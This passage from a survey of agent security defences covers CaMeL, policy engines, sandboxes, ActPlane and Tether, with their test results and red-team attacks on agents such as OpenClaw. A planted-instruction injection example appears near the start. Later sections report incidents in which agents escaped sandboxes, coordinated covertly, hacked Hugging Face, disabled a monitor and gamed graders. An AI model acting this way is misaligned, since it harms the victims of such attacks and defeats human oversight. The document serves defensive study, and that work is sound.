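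*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) demonstrates this with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asks the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator gets the data from a database agent and passes the summary to a notification agent. The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents keep to their plans because their planners never read the data. But the notification agent treats the coordinator's whole message as its user's request, so its planner reads the planted instruction and adds the email to its plan.

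The same thing could happen when A forwards B's explanation to C. Multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, sends instructions and data through separate channels. C's planner would read "update the rates from the attached table" but not the table, which would stay hidden in a variable.

In their extension of AgentDojo to groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small difference between the last two understates the problem, because an attacker who knows about the gap can target it, as in the demonstration. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models tested. These tests used no policies on data, so they show only that attackers couldn't change the agents' plans. When the agents belong to different companies, the method also requires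 the receiving harness to keep the two channels apart, which the sender can't easily check.

In LACUNA, when an agent's code calls another agent, the new agent inherits permission to use everything available at that point in the program, including values the first agent has just created. The code around the call has to withhold anything the new agent shouldn't have.

### What formal verification proves

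Cutler and colleagues (2024), who developed the Cedar policy language, wrote a mathematical model of it and proved properties of the model with Lean, a program that checks proofs. They also run the model and the production engine on many random inputs and compare the answers. The proofs apply only to the model, but the comparison gives good but incomplete evidence that the production engine behaves the same way.

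A solver can also check whether a particular set of Cedar rules would ever let C send a message to B, which helps when there are too many rules for a person to check. But if a rule lets C contact the firm's "partners" and someone lists B as a partner by mistake, a verified engine will still allow the message, because the rules permit it. Similarly, Progent's solver shows that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but it doesn't show that the old one was right.

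A rule's restrictions can also be lost between components. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the policy records this correctly. The system then gives the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential correctly but would also accept a message to Bob.

A tool's behavior can change too. If the tool that runs C's tests starts sending its logs to an outside service, the engine will still allow it because its name and arguments are the same. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool an "effect contract" that lists what it may read, change and send, and to whom. The engine could compare these effects with the policy before each call, but someone would have to update the contract whenever the tool changed.

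## Sandboxes and policy engines compared in experiments

A policy engine that checks tool calls decides before the tool runs, so it has only the request to go on. A sandbox applies its limits while the tool runs, but has no information about why the tool needs a file. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, list what each check has available:

| Action | Check on the tool call | Sandbox |
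|---|---|---|
| Read a file | The path in the request | The file that the path leads to |
| Write a file | The path in the request | Whether that location is writable |
| Send a web request | The service's name and the message | The network address |
| Run a shell command | The text of the command | The files and connections the command tries to use |

If agent C asks to run a script called update_rates, the policy engine receives the script's name but can't tell from it which files the script opens. The sandbox can stop the script from opening a forbidden file. But an ordinary sandbox keeps no history, so it treats a connection the same way whether or not C has already read the salaries.

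### Three commands

Sistla and colleagues illustrate the importance of history with an agent that may read a confidential inventory of servers for local checks. It may also upload a status report to an outside code-sharing site. The agent runs three commands:

1. Upload `report.txt` to the site.
2. Copy the inventory over `report.txt`.
3. Upload `report.txt` to the site.

The two upload commands are identical, but only the first should go through. By the third command, the report contains the inventory.

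| | Upload the report | Copy the inventory over it | Upload it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static sandbox | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Tool-call rule based on file name and host | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Monitor that labels files | Allows, because the report is public | Allows, and labels the report confidential | Denies |

The sandbox has to permit reading the inventory, writing the report and reaching the site, because the agent's job requires all three. A developer could block network access, but that would also stop the harmless upload. The tool-call rule permits uploads of `report.txt` and could forbid uploads from the inventory's folder. But by the third command, the confidential data is in a different folder under a permitted name.

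A policy engine can also keep a log of past calls. Amazon's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about earlier events, by default within the last 24 hours. A rule against uploading a file copied from the inventory would deny the third command, provided that the agent copies files with a tool that names the source and destination. If the agent first copies the inventory to a temporary file, the rule no longer matches, and the developer needs another one for two copies in a row. With m ways to copy a file, covering every chain of up to k copies takes

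m + m² + … + mᵏ

patterns. Three ways of copying and up to four copies already require 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies escapes them all. A broader rule could deny any upload of a file written after the agent read the inventory, but it would also block a new report copied from a public template. A monitor that labels files needs only one rule, because every copy carries the label with it.

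Sistla and colleagues wrote the policies themselves and compared them only in theory, so the example shows what each kind of rule can express but doesn't measure how often real agents run into the problem.

### How many rules need history?

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 84 instruction files that developers wrote for coding agents, taken from 64 popular public code repositories. They divided the files into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, which required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does, and the rest described the project.

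| What a check needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Use one way of declaring variables |
| A single system event | 29% | Never push code to the main branch |
| The history of several events | 16% | Run all the tests before committing code |

Policies that need history are a minority, but 81% of the repositories contain at least one. They are also the hardest to write as rules, because 95% of them depend on details outside the policy's text, such as which command runs "all the tests". So a security team can't write one fixed set of rules for every project.

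Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. Many of the policies concern development habits, so a firm can't use the 16% to estimate what share of its security rules needs history.

### How ActPlane enforces a rule

ActPlane has a language model turn such policies into precise rules, which the Linux kernel then enforces. It uses eBPF, a kernel feature that runs small programs at chosen points, such as when a process opens a file. In simplified form, a rule for C might be:

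```
kill "git commit"
  unless the payroll tests have succeeded
  since the last change to the payroll code
because "Run the payroll tests before committing."
```

Suppose C edits the code, passes the tests, edits the code again and then runs a script that commits the result. The second edit invalidates the test pass, so the kernel stops the commit, and the harness gives C's model the reason. A tool-call rule that looks for "git commit" would miss the commit because C's request contains only the script's name.

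ActPlane also labels processes, files and network endpoints. A process that reads the salary file gets a label, which spreads to the files it writes and the processes it starts. Another rule can then block network connections from any process with that label. A rule can end a process, block an operation before it happens, or merely send the agent a message.

Rules that name a program have a loophole. C could commit code with its own Git program, and the rule above wouldn't match. The kernel would still observe that program's file accesses and connections, so a rule about those would work.

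### Rules that sub-agents can't weaken

ActPlane groups rules into policy domains, each of which covers a process and everything it starts. A new domain inherits all its parent's rules and can only add to them. Suppose the firm loads the rule "salary data must not reach the network" before A starts, and A adds "write only in the payroll folder" for C. C can forbid its own sub-agent from deleting files, but neither C nor the sub-agent can remove the two inherited rules.

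The kernel checks each proposed change and rejects any that would alter an inherited rule. If an inherited rule exempts processes with a certain label, the kernel also stops a sub-agent from getting around the rule by creating that label for itself.

Domains apply to processes, and Claude Code's sub-agents share a process with their parent session, so they would also share its domain unless the harness started their commands separately.

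Zheng and colleagues claim a safety guarantee only for rules loaded before the agent starts. An agent can write more rules while working, but by then it may have read an attacker's text. If the planted request has already misled C, C may write a useless rule or none at all, and only the inherited rules protect the salaries. The rules C writes can help when it is only forgetful, for instance by stopping it from committing untested code.

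### ActPlane's tests

Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from 15 repositories and had a model write five traces, or records of coding work, for each rule. Two traces followed the rule, and the other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a command hidden in a file that seemed harmless. The researchers replayed all 190 traces under five systems and let an agent continue each one for up to five more steps.

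A language model then judged the results. It counted a violation as corrected only if the system intervened and informed the agent of the problem, so that the agent could work towards following the rule.

| System | Correct overall | Violations corrected, out of 114 | False alarms, out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 28 |
| Text patterns applied to tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 28 |
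| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 24 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 1 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 18 |

A system that never intervened would score 40%, because 76 of the 190 traces break no rule. The three tool-layer systems therefore did little better overall than no system. They handled direct violations about as well as ActPlane did, but corrected almost none of the indirect ones. Two-thirds of the violations were indirect by design, so ActPlane's lead would shrink in a setting where agents mostly break rules directly. FIDES was also at a disadvantage because its labels track data between tool calls, which doesn't help enforce a rule about running tests.

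The version without explanations detected 75.4% of the violations, nearly as many as the full system's 77.2%. It scored much lower, at 53.7%, because the agent received only a generic refusal and usually didn't change course. This version still used ActPlane's labels and history, and the test included no ordinary sandbox, so the results don't show how an ordinary sandbox would perform.

Full ActPlane raised 18 false alarms, on 24% of the harmless traces. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of them to rules that the translating model had written too broadly. The judge counted any unnecessary warning as a false alarm, which may explain why the same engine raised only one when it gave no explanations. Some of the 18 may therefore have been distracting messages that blocked no work.

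After the test, the researchers showed the translating model the 28 violations that ActPlane had failed to correct and let it revise the rules. The new rules corrected 26 of them. The rerun covered only those 28 traces, so the revised rules may cause new false alarms on other traces.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a compilation of the Linux kernel, which starts many processes and opens many files, by 6.5%. With 100 rules, the slowdown was no more than 8.4%. No rule took effect during these measurements, so they exclude the time an agent spends responding to a refusal.

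ActPlane didn't seem to hinder useful work. On 21 coding tasks, the score for implementation and testing was 9.7 percentage points higher with ActPlane than with no enforcement. The researchers chose these tasks from a set of 217 because each contained something ActPlane could enforce.

Another test of ActPlane used 361 workplace tasks that an agent could complete only by causing a harmful side effect, such as leaking credentials or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent caused the harm in 106 tasks. Using rules that a model wrote from each task's description, ActPlane prevented the harm in 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had handled safely without it.

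This result is weak evidence about planted web pages, because the description here often named the harmful action, so the model could write a rule against it in advance. In the payroll example, the employee's request would contain no hint of the attack. Among the 28 tasks that ActPlane missed, some harms were in a chat message or a file's contents, and others happened inside a separate service such as a database.

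### Tether runs the command before deciding

Tether, which Sistla and colleagues built at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, also observes what programs do, but it can undo their changes to files. It handles each shell command in four steps:

1. The command runs on a disposable file layer. It can read the machine's real files, but any changes it makes go into the separate layer.
2. Tether records the command's system calls, and a proxy holds each outgoing web request.
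3. Tether translates the record into 11 kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
4. A policy engine checks these actions against the labels on the files. If it permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real files, and otherwise it discards them.

The proxy releases a web request once the policy has permitted everything the command has done so far. If the command breaks a rule later, Tether can discard the command's file changes but can't recall the request.

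Tether labels the agent's context separately from the files. When the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report becomes confidential, but the context stays public because the model hasn't received the contents. The agent can still upload public files. If a command prints the inventory, the context becomes confidential too, and Tether blocks later uploads to outside sites. This is less restrictive than a rule that closes the network as soon as any program opens the inventory.

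### What the proofs cover

Tether's rules are written in Lean, so the same text can be run as the policy and used in proofs about it. Sistla and colleagues proved some facts that hold for every policy in this language, including that adding a permissive rule can never cancel a denial and that a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

They also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy they used in their tests. One is that data labelled "secret" never enters the agent's context if the context starts without any. Another is that secret data never reaches an outside host. These properties hold for action sequences of any length. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks every step, so the result doesn't depend on trusting the model.

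The proofs start from Tether's list of actions. If the tracing software misses a copy, that copy has no label, and the policy engine follows its rules and permits the upload. To find such gaps, the researchers generated scripts that move data in many ways and had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack the system in a small test environment. An early version let 40% of these attacks through, partly because it missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of fixes, none succeeded. This is good evidence that the known gaps are closed, but Anderson's caution about hired attackers applies here too, since failed attacks don't prove that no gap remains.

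### What "100% of attacks" means

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a benchmark of system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena, a benchmark of software work on larger systems with several services. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands. They ran Auto Mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy in its instructions.

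| Benchmark and monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest, Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena, Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena, Auto Mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
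| LinuxArena, Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Tether did much better on the first benchmark. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy missed two attacks but blocked a third as many harmless runs as Tether, so a firm that could tolerate a rare missed attack might prefer it there.

Most of Tether's 74 false alarms came from edits to protected system files. The task hadn't requested these edits, and a firm might want to block them anyway. Another 17 came from commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files even if the agent isn't looking for them.

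These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs with background processes or database queries, as well as attacks that break no rule about where data goes, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit.

They report that 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs require judging the content, which Tether can't do. A further 36.3% and 71.5% involve background processes or databases. Tether can intercept these, but only with a stricter policy that forbids them or asks the user about them.

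The paper gives no counts for these groups and doesn't make clear which runs the percentages are based on. If they are based on every run the researchers could replay, only 35.5% of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% of LinuxArena were in scope. Assuming attacks follow the same pattern, Tether would stop about 6 of every 100 LinuxArena attacks by tracking data and about 72 by forbidding background processes and databases, and would miss the other 22. If the percentages instead cover only the runs left over from the main test, the share in scope could be much larger.

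On either reading, "100%" means every attack that Tether could trace. The stricter policy would also interfere with ordinary server work, which often needs a database, and the 5.0% false-alarm rate doesn't include that interference.

The rates may also be worse on new tasks. Sistla and colleagues refined their shared rules on the benchmark runs until the policy stopped blocking too much harmless work, so the test wasn't independent of the design. Even at a false alarm rate of 4.7%, the average over both benchmarks, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for each attack it stopped if one run in 1,000 were an attack. Tether's current tracing method also slows commands significantly, though the researchers don't report by how much.

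### OpenShell, a shipped combination

Some products already combine sandboxes and policy engines. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that as of July, Google's Gemini CLI paired an operating-system sandbox with policy files, while OpenCode relied on permission rules alone.

OpenShell is an open-source program from the chip company Nvidia that puts an agent such as Claude Code or Codex inside a sandbox with a policy engine. It restricts file access with Landlock and system calls with seccomp. According to Nvidia, these limits are fixed once the sandbox is created, but an administrator can change the network rules while the agent is working. The sandbox can reach the network only through a separate supervisor. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that the supervisor can let an agent read from a service but not write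 to it, and that the controls also apply to sub-agents.

An agent in OpenShell can ask the supervisor for more network access. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* describes a logic-based checker that verifies which permissions a policy would grant. Nvidia tested this setup with agents that tried to gain write access to a protected code repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports that an AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one proposal. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. This supports backing up a model's judgement with a fixed check, but the test lasted nine hours in total and covered only one kind of goal.

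According to Sistla and colleagues, OpenShell would still allow all three commands in the inventory example. It can restrict which program contacts the site and inspect the message, but it doesn't record that the report now contains the inventory.

### When the approved destination receives the secret

Singh and Srinivasa compared a tool-call guard, a sandbox and both together on the same tasks. Some tasks required the agent to send a report to an approved service. The sandbox had no network connection, so in the combined version a program outside the sandbox delivered any request the guard approved. In some attacks, the agent received a planted instruction to include a secret in the report.

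| Set-up | Attack runs that caused harm, out of 36 | Ordinary runs completed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| No guard or sandbox | 12 | 24 |
| Guard | 6 | 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 | 12 |
| Both, with outside delivery | 4 | 24 |
| Both, with outside delivery and a text check | 2 | 24 |

The sandbox prevented all observed harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. Outside delivery restored the uploads but also let secrets out, because the guard checked each message's destination but not its contents. The text check searched messages for complete lines from the secret file, so it missed the secret value when the agent sent it without the label that preceded it on its line.

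The researchers found the same trade-off with OpenShell and a separate guard called SafeAgents. OpenShell alone had no harmful outcome in 12 attack runs, but completed only two of four ordinary runs. With SafeAgents and the researchers' own program for outside delivery, the system completed all four ordinary runs, but the secret got out in two of the seven attack runs they could score. Because the delivery program wasn't part of OpenShell and they had switched OpenShell's network access off completely, the test doesn't measure how well Nvidia's supervisor would control the same upload.

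A stricter rule worked when the permitted message was known in advance. The researchers first allowed only four exact texts, which stopped both attacks but also rejected both harmless reports because of how the agent had written a line break. When they accepted equivalent ways of writing those texts, both reports went through and both attacks still failed. The firm could restrict C's "pass" or "fail" in the same way, but not a free-form explanation.

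Singh and Srinivasa used one model and ran each task twice per set-up, so their counts show that these failures can happen but not how common they are.

### The approaches side by side

The developers of ActPlane, Tether and OpenShell ran their own tests, on different tasks and with different definitions of success. Singh and Srinivasa tested OpenShell as outsiders, but they wrote the guard and the delivery program in their main comparison. The systems therefore can't be ranked by their percentages. Their overheads aren't directly comparable either. For example, *Permission Denied* (2026) cites a 2.8-fold token overhead for CaMeL, while ActPlane's developers measured computing time.

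| Approach | What it observes | What it stops | What it misses | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-call engine | The tool's name and arguments, plus any history the harness supplies | Forbidden requests, recipients and message texts | Actions inside scripts and other programs | 24–28 false alarms in 76 harmless traces in ActPlane's test, 2.8-fold token overhead for CaMeL |
| Static sandbox | Each access to a file or the network | Access outside fixed limits, including by scripts | Misuse of permitted files and hosts | 12 of 24 ordinary runs failed with the network closed |
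| ActPlane | System events, their order and labels on processes and files | Indirect violations and actions in the wrong order | Harmful content, and changes inside other services | 18 false alarms in 76 harmless traces, 1.9–8.4% slowdown |
| Tether | A command's effects before they reach the real files, and labels on files | Leaks through any number of traced copies | Harmful content, and the details of background and database work | 2.3% and 5.0% of in-scope harmless runs blocked, unmeasured slowdown |
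| OpenShell | File accesses, system calls and outgoing requests | Access outside its policy, including by sub-agents | Confidential data copied into a file that the agent may upload | 2 of 4 ordinary runs failed with the network closed |

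## Evidence from products, deployments and incidents

Most of the head-to-head comparisons used research prototypes or setups the testers arranged themselves. People who install an agent often keep its default settings and add extensions written by strangers. Some failures show up only when a company runs hundreds of agents at once.

### Attacks on four open-source agents

Pirch and colleagues attacked the four agents whose designs they had examined. OpenClaw is a general-purpose assistant, and IronClaw is a similar agent that prioritizes security. Nanobot has a core loop of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container. The researchers used the recommended settings, so they turned on Nanobot's sandbox, which is off by default.

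Each agent ran in its own virtual machine, which the researchers reset to a saved clean state before every run. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether the attacker's goal was achieved, such as changing a protected file. The researchers didn't rely on the machine's final state, because an agent can undo an action before the run ends.

They tried 16 attacks, each up to three times, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once. The attacker could either send the agent messages or supply a skill, a third-party add-on. Some attacks didn't apply to every agent, so the table gives the number of successes out of the attacks that applied.

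| Target of the attack | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls and add-on code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between add-ons | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| The agent's program, settings and secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs and security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
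| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

None of the agents withstood every attack. Pirch and colleagues point out that only seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw, and credit both its security design and its smaller set of features. Seven also succeeded against Nanobot, although more of the attacks applied to it. There were too few attacks to rank the two agents by these totals.

### Which failures isolation would have prevented

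The third row of the table shows the effect of sandboxes most clearly. OpenClaw, which doesn't use one by default, stopped none of the five attacks on its program, settings and secrets. The other three agents together stopped 13 of 15. According to Pirch and colleagues, small mistakes let the remaining two through. One changed IronClaw's configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's system prompt, its standing instructions.

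NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with a network filter, so comparing the two comes close to a controlled test of those defences. They stopped five of the 16 attacks: attempts to change the agent's program or configuration, read secrets from its environment, collect stored credentials or fetch an arbitrary web page. The other 11 still worked. These included all five attacks on the separation between users and between add-ons, because a sandbox around the whole agent does not separate the users and add-ons that share it.

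On all four agents, one user could obtain another user's private data. For example, if several employees shared agent A, one could learn what another had told it. Pirch and colleagues argue that operating systems solved this problem long ago by isolating processes, and that an agent could likewise keep a separate session and workspace for each user. By their grouping, ordinary isolation would have prevented ten of OpenClaw's 16 failures, five that a sandbox addresses and five that crossed between users or add-ons. They didn't build the missing isolation and repeat the attacks, so their claim about the second five is untested.

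The remaining failures need other remedies. All four agents would message outsiders, although their designers meant them only to reply, and preventing that takes a rule restricting whom they can message. Logs need storage that only the harness can write to and that nobody can later alter. Isolation can only limit the damage from planted commands.

The researchers assumed a secure initial pairing, so that an agent knows which account is writing to it. The test therefore doesn't measure how well these products authenticate callers.

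### The same attacks with other models

The main test used Qwen 3.5, an open model that is good at calling tools. The researchers designed the attacks to target the software around the model and repeated them on two of the agents with other models:

| Successful attacks | Qwen 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, out of 16 | 16 | 9 | 11 | 5 |
| IronClaw, out of 12 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

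Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model hardly affects a substantial part of the attacks. This fits the results on IronClaw better than those on OpenClaw, where GPT-5.5 alone prevented 11 attacks that Qwen had carried out. But to save money, the researchers didn't reword the attacks on OpenClaw when a model refused. On IronClaw, an attack that Gemini 2.5 Pro had refused worked once they reworded it, so a persistent attacker could probably get more than five attacks past GPT-5.5.

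A compliant model is still a sensible choice for this kind of test, because if the model refuses an attack, the test can't show whether the harness would have stopped it. Estimating how likely an attack is to succeed today also requires the other columns and far more than three trials per attack.

### OpenClaw's record and the defaults of other products

OpenClaw appeared in November 2025, and by 27 April 2026 it had more than 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity. In February, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills. Pirch and colleagues found a wide gap between OpenClaw's published security plans and its code.

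The number of known flaws depends partly on how many people look for them. OpenClaw was the sixth most popular project on GitHub by May, so a lesser-known agent with fewer known flaws isn't necessarily safer. The malicious skills are stronger evidence of risk, because they show that attackers already consider these agents worth attacking.

The protection a user gets by default varies a great deal. This table combines the defaults that Pirch and colleagues describe with those in the documentation for Codex and Claude Code.

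| Product | Sandbox with default settings |
|---|---|
| Codex | Around commands |
| NemoClaw | Around the whole agent |
| IronClaw | Around tools that it runs directly, but not those it reaches through MCP |
| Claude Code | None until the user turns it on |
| Nanobot | None until the user turns it on, and available only on Linux |
| OpenClaw | None |

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting AI systems in use, drawing on academic work and documentation from four vendors. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use. The rating measures availability, so it doesn't show that customers turn the protection on or that it withstands attack. Ansari finds that the ratings hold only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. A second rater scored seven of the 20 and gave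 the same rating to five.

### July: contact between isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. It meant to keep the agents in a sandbox, isolated from one another and from the internet, but both boundaries failed. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

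METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

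The failures began before July. This timeline combines Shivam's reporting in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* with Kahn's (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs begin leaving notes for one another |
| Late May | Agents gain access to the internet |
| Early July | OpenAI takes the compromised internal service offline and rebuilds it |
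| 8 July | Agents begin rebuilding their message board |
| 9–13 July | Agents take about 17,600 recorded actions in the attack, with about two and a half days inside Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20 July | OpenAI discovers that its agents were responsible and moves to stop them |

So rebuilding one service kept the agents apart for a few days at most. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that for two months nobody realised what the agents were doing. They also obtained credentials inside OpenAI and exposed some of the company's internal data to the public internet. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with cybersecurity benchmarks.

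These several hundred agents overstepped their tasks without being misled by an outside attacker. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and looked for ways around the automatic scoring. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses difficult tasks "without a safe exit" as part of the explanation.

A hierarchy formed on the message board even though OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, whereas in the laboratory studies of peer influence, researchers had written the agents' roles into their prompts. One agent issued about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and the agents that received its assignments often delegated further. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had records of receiving work that traced back to that agent. One agent reasoned that it should "obey collective", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI*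 (2026).

So agents can defer to their peers even when no prompt tells them to. But the published figures aren't enough to calculate how often they do, because they don't show how many agents read a request and ignored it. About 500 of the 1,200 agents didn't join the attack, and they may have declined, been busy with something else or never received the request.

### Who investigated the July incident

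Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own side. OpenAI published a 38-page report on the whole two months, and METR published a 91-page report on only the week of the attack. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and let the three researchers into its offices for only a few days.

The researchers had too much material to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They noticed no specific lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected one. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, described the AI analysis as "very credulous", because the rogue agents' own reasoning often swayed the model.

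These weaknesses matter most for claims about why the agents acted, because those claims depend on interpreting what the agents wrote, and a credulous reader does the most harm there. They matter less for the dates and extent of the intrusion, which Hugging Face's records support independently of OpenAI.

METR has since urged companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead or closely review the most serious investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants those researchers to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

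### September: an alert that didn't stop the run

In August, OpenAI announced stronger isolation for untrusted code, tighter network restrictions and fewer standing privileges. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also describes a new rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

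On 20 September, an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no access. It sent at least 20 queries to an outside chatbot, including one that asked for the capital of France. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the sequence:

1. About 12 minutes after the first successful query, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert.
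2. Three minutes later, a staff member acknowledged it.
3. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't.
4. About two and a half hours after the alert, staff stopped the run by hand.

The run therefore continued for roughly five times as long as the August rule allowed, if that rule applied to it. Detection was quick, but the network restriction failed, then the automatic stop, and finally the human response that should have made up for the failed stop. Without a working stop, the monitor couldn't enforce anything in Schneider's sense.

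The queries seem harmless, but an agent that can send a question to an outside service might also be able to send it data. OpenAI paused training with tools on its most capable models and said it would not resume training the model involved. Kahn notes that the incident was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since the August changes, and infers that those changes were insufficient. The research firm Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange the same weekend, on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to Kahn's questions about this.

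The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, who asked whether OpenAI would find the root cause or apply a quick fix and resume training. Lawmakers proposed mandatory "kill switches" for dangerous AI systems. Experts doubt that these would be enough, since large models run in many data centres that one company may not control. The September case was easier because OpenAI needed to stop only one of its own training runs, which is something a company can test regularly.

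### Later reports and the problem of counting

In October, *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system* (Rao, 2026) reported that agents had switched off one of the company's own safeguards. A safeguard that an agent can switch off doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be tamper-proof. In November, *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) described another internal model that tried to get past its network limits, and one that tried to mislead the AI systems grading its work.

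Companies other than OpenAI are also affected. In May, before the Hugging Face attack, METR published a report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from sandboxes or gained extra privileges, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

These reports show that a boundary can fail and often identify which one did. They can't be used to calculate a failure rate because they leave out comparable runs that ended without trouble. The number of failures is also uncertain. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over at least 80 alleged cyber incidents, of which the company had publicly reported 27, according to IBTimes UK. The 80 include cases in which OpenAI lost control of an agent but no attack succeeded. No court has tested the allegations.

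OpenAI denied neglecting safety. According to Inc. Russia, the company said that it had investigated the July attack thoroughly and that all major developers face such risks. A longer public list of incidents could mean that a company runs more agents, contains them less well or discloses more. Representative Suhas Subramanyam complained to The Indian Express that reporting is voluntary in the United States. Without mandatory reporting, these explanations are hard to tell apart.

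A case report also can't show how another design would have performed. OpenAI tried to find out by running its upgraded monitoring on a simulation of the July incident. The monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes its staff could have stopped the attack in that time.

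The company ran this test itself, after it knew what the attack looked like, and a new attack may look different. The result also depends on someone responding promptly to the alert, which did not happen on 20 September.

### Training without the internet

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, using a collection of saved web pages. Agents may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has approved.

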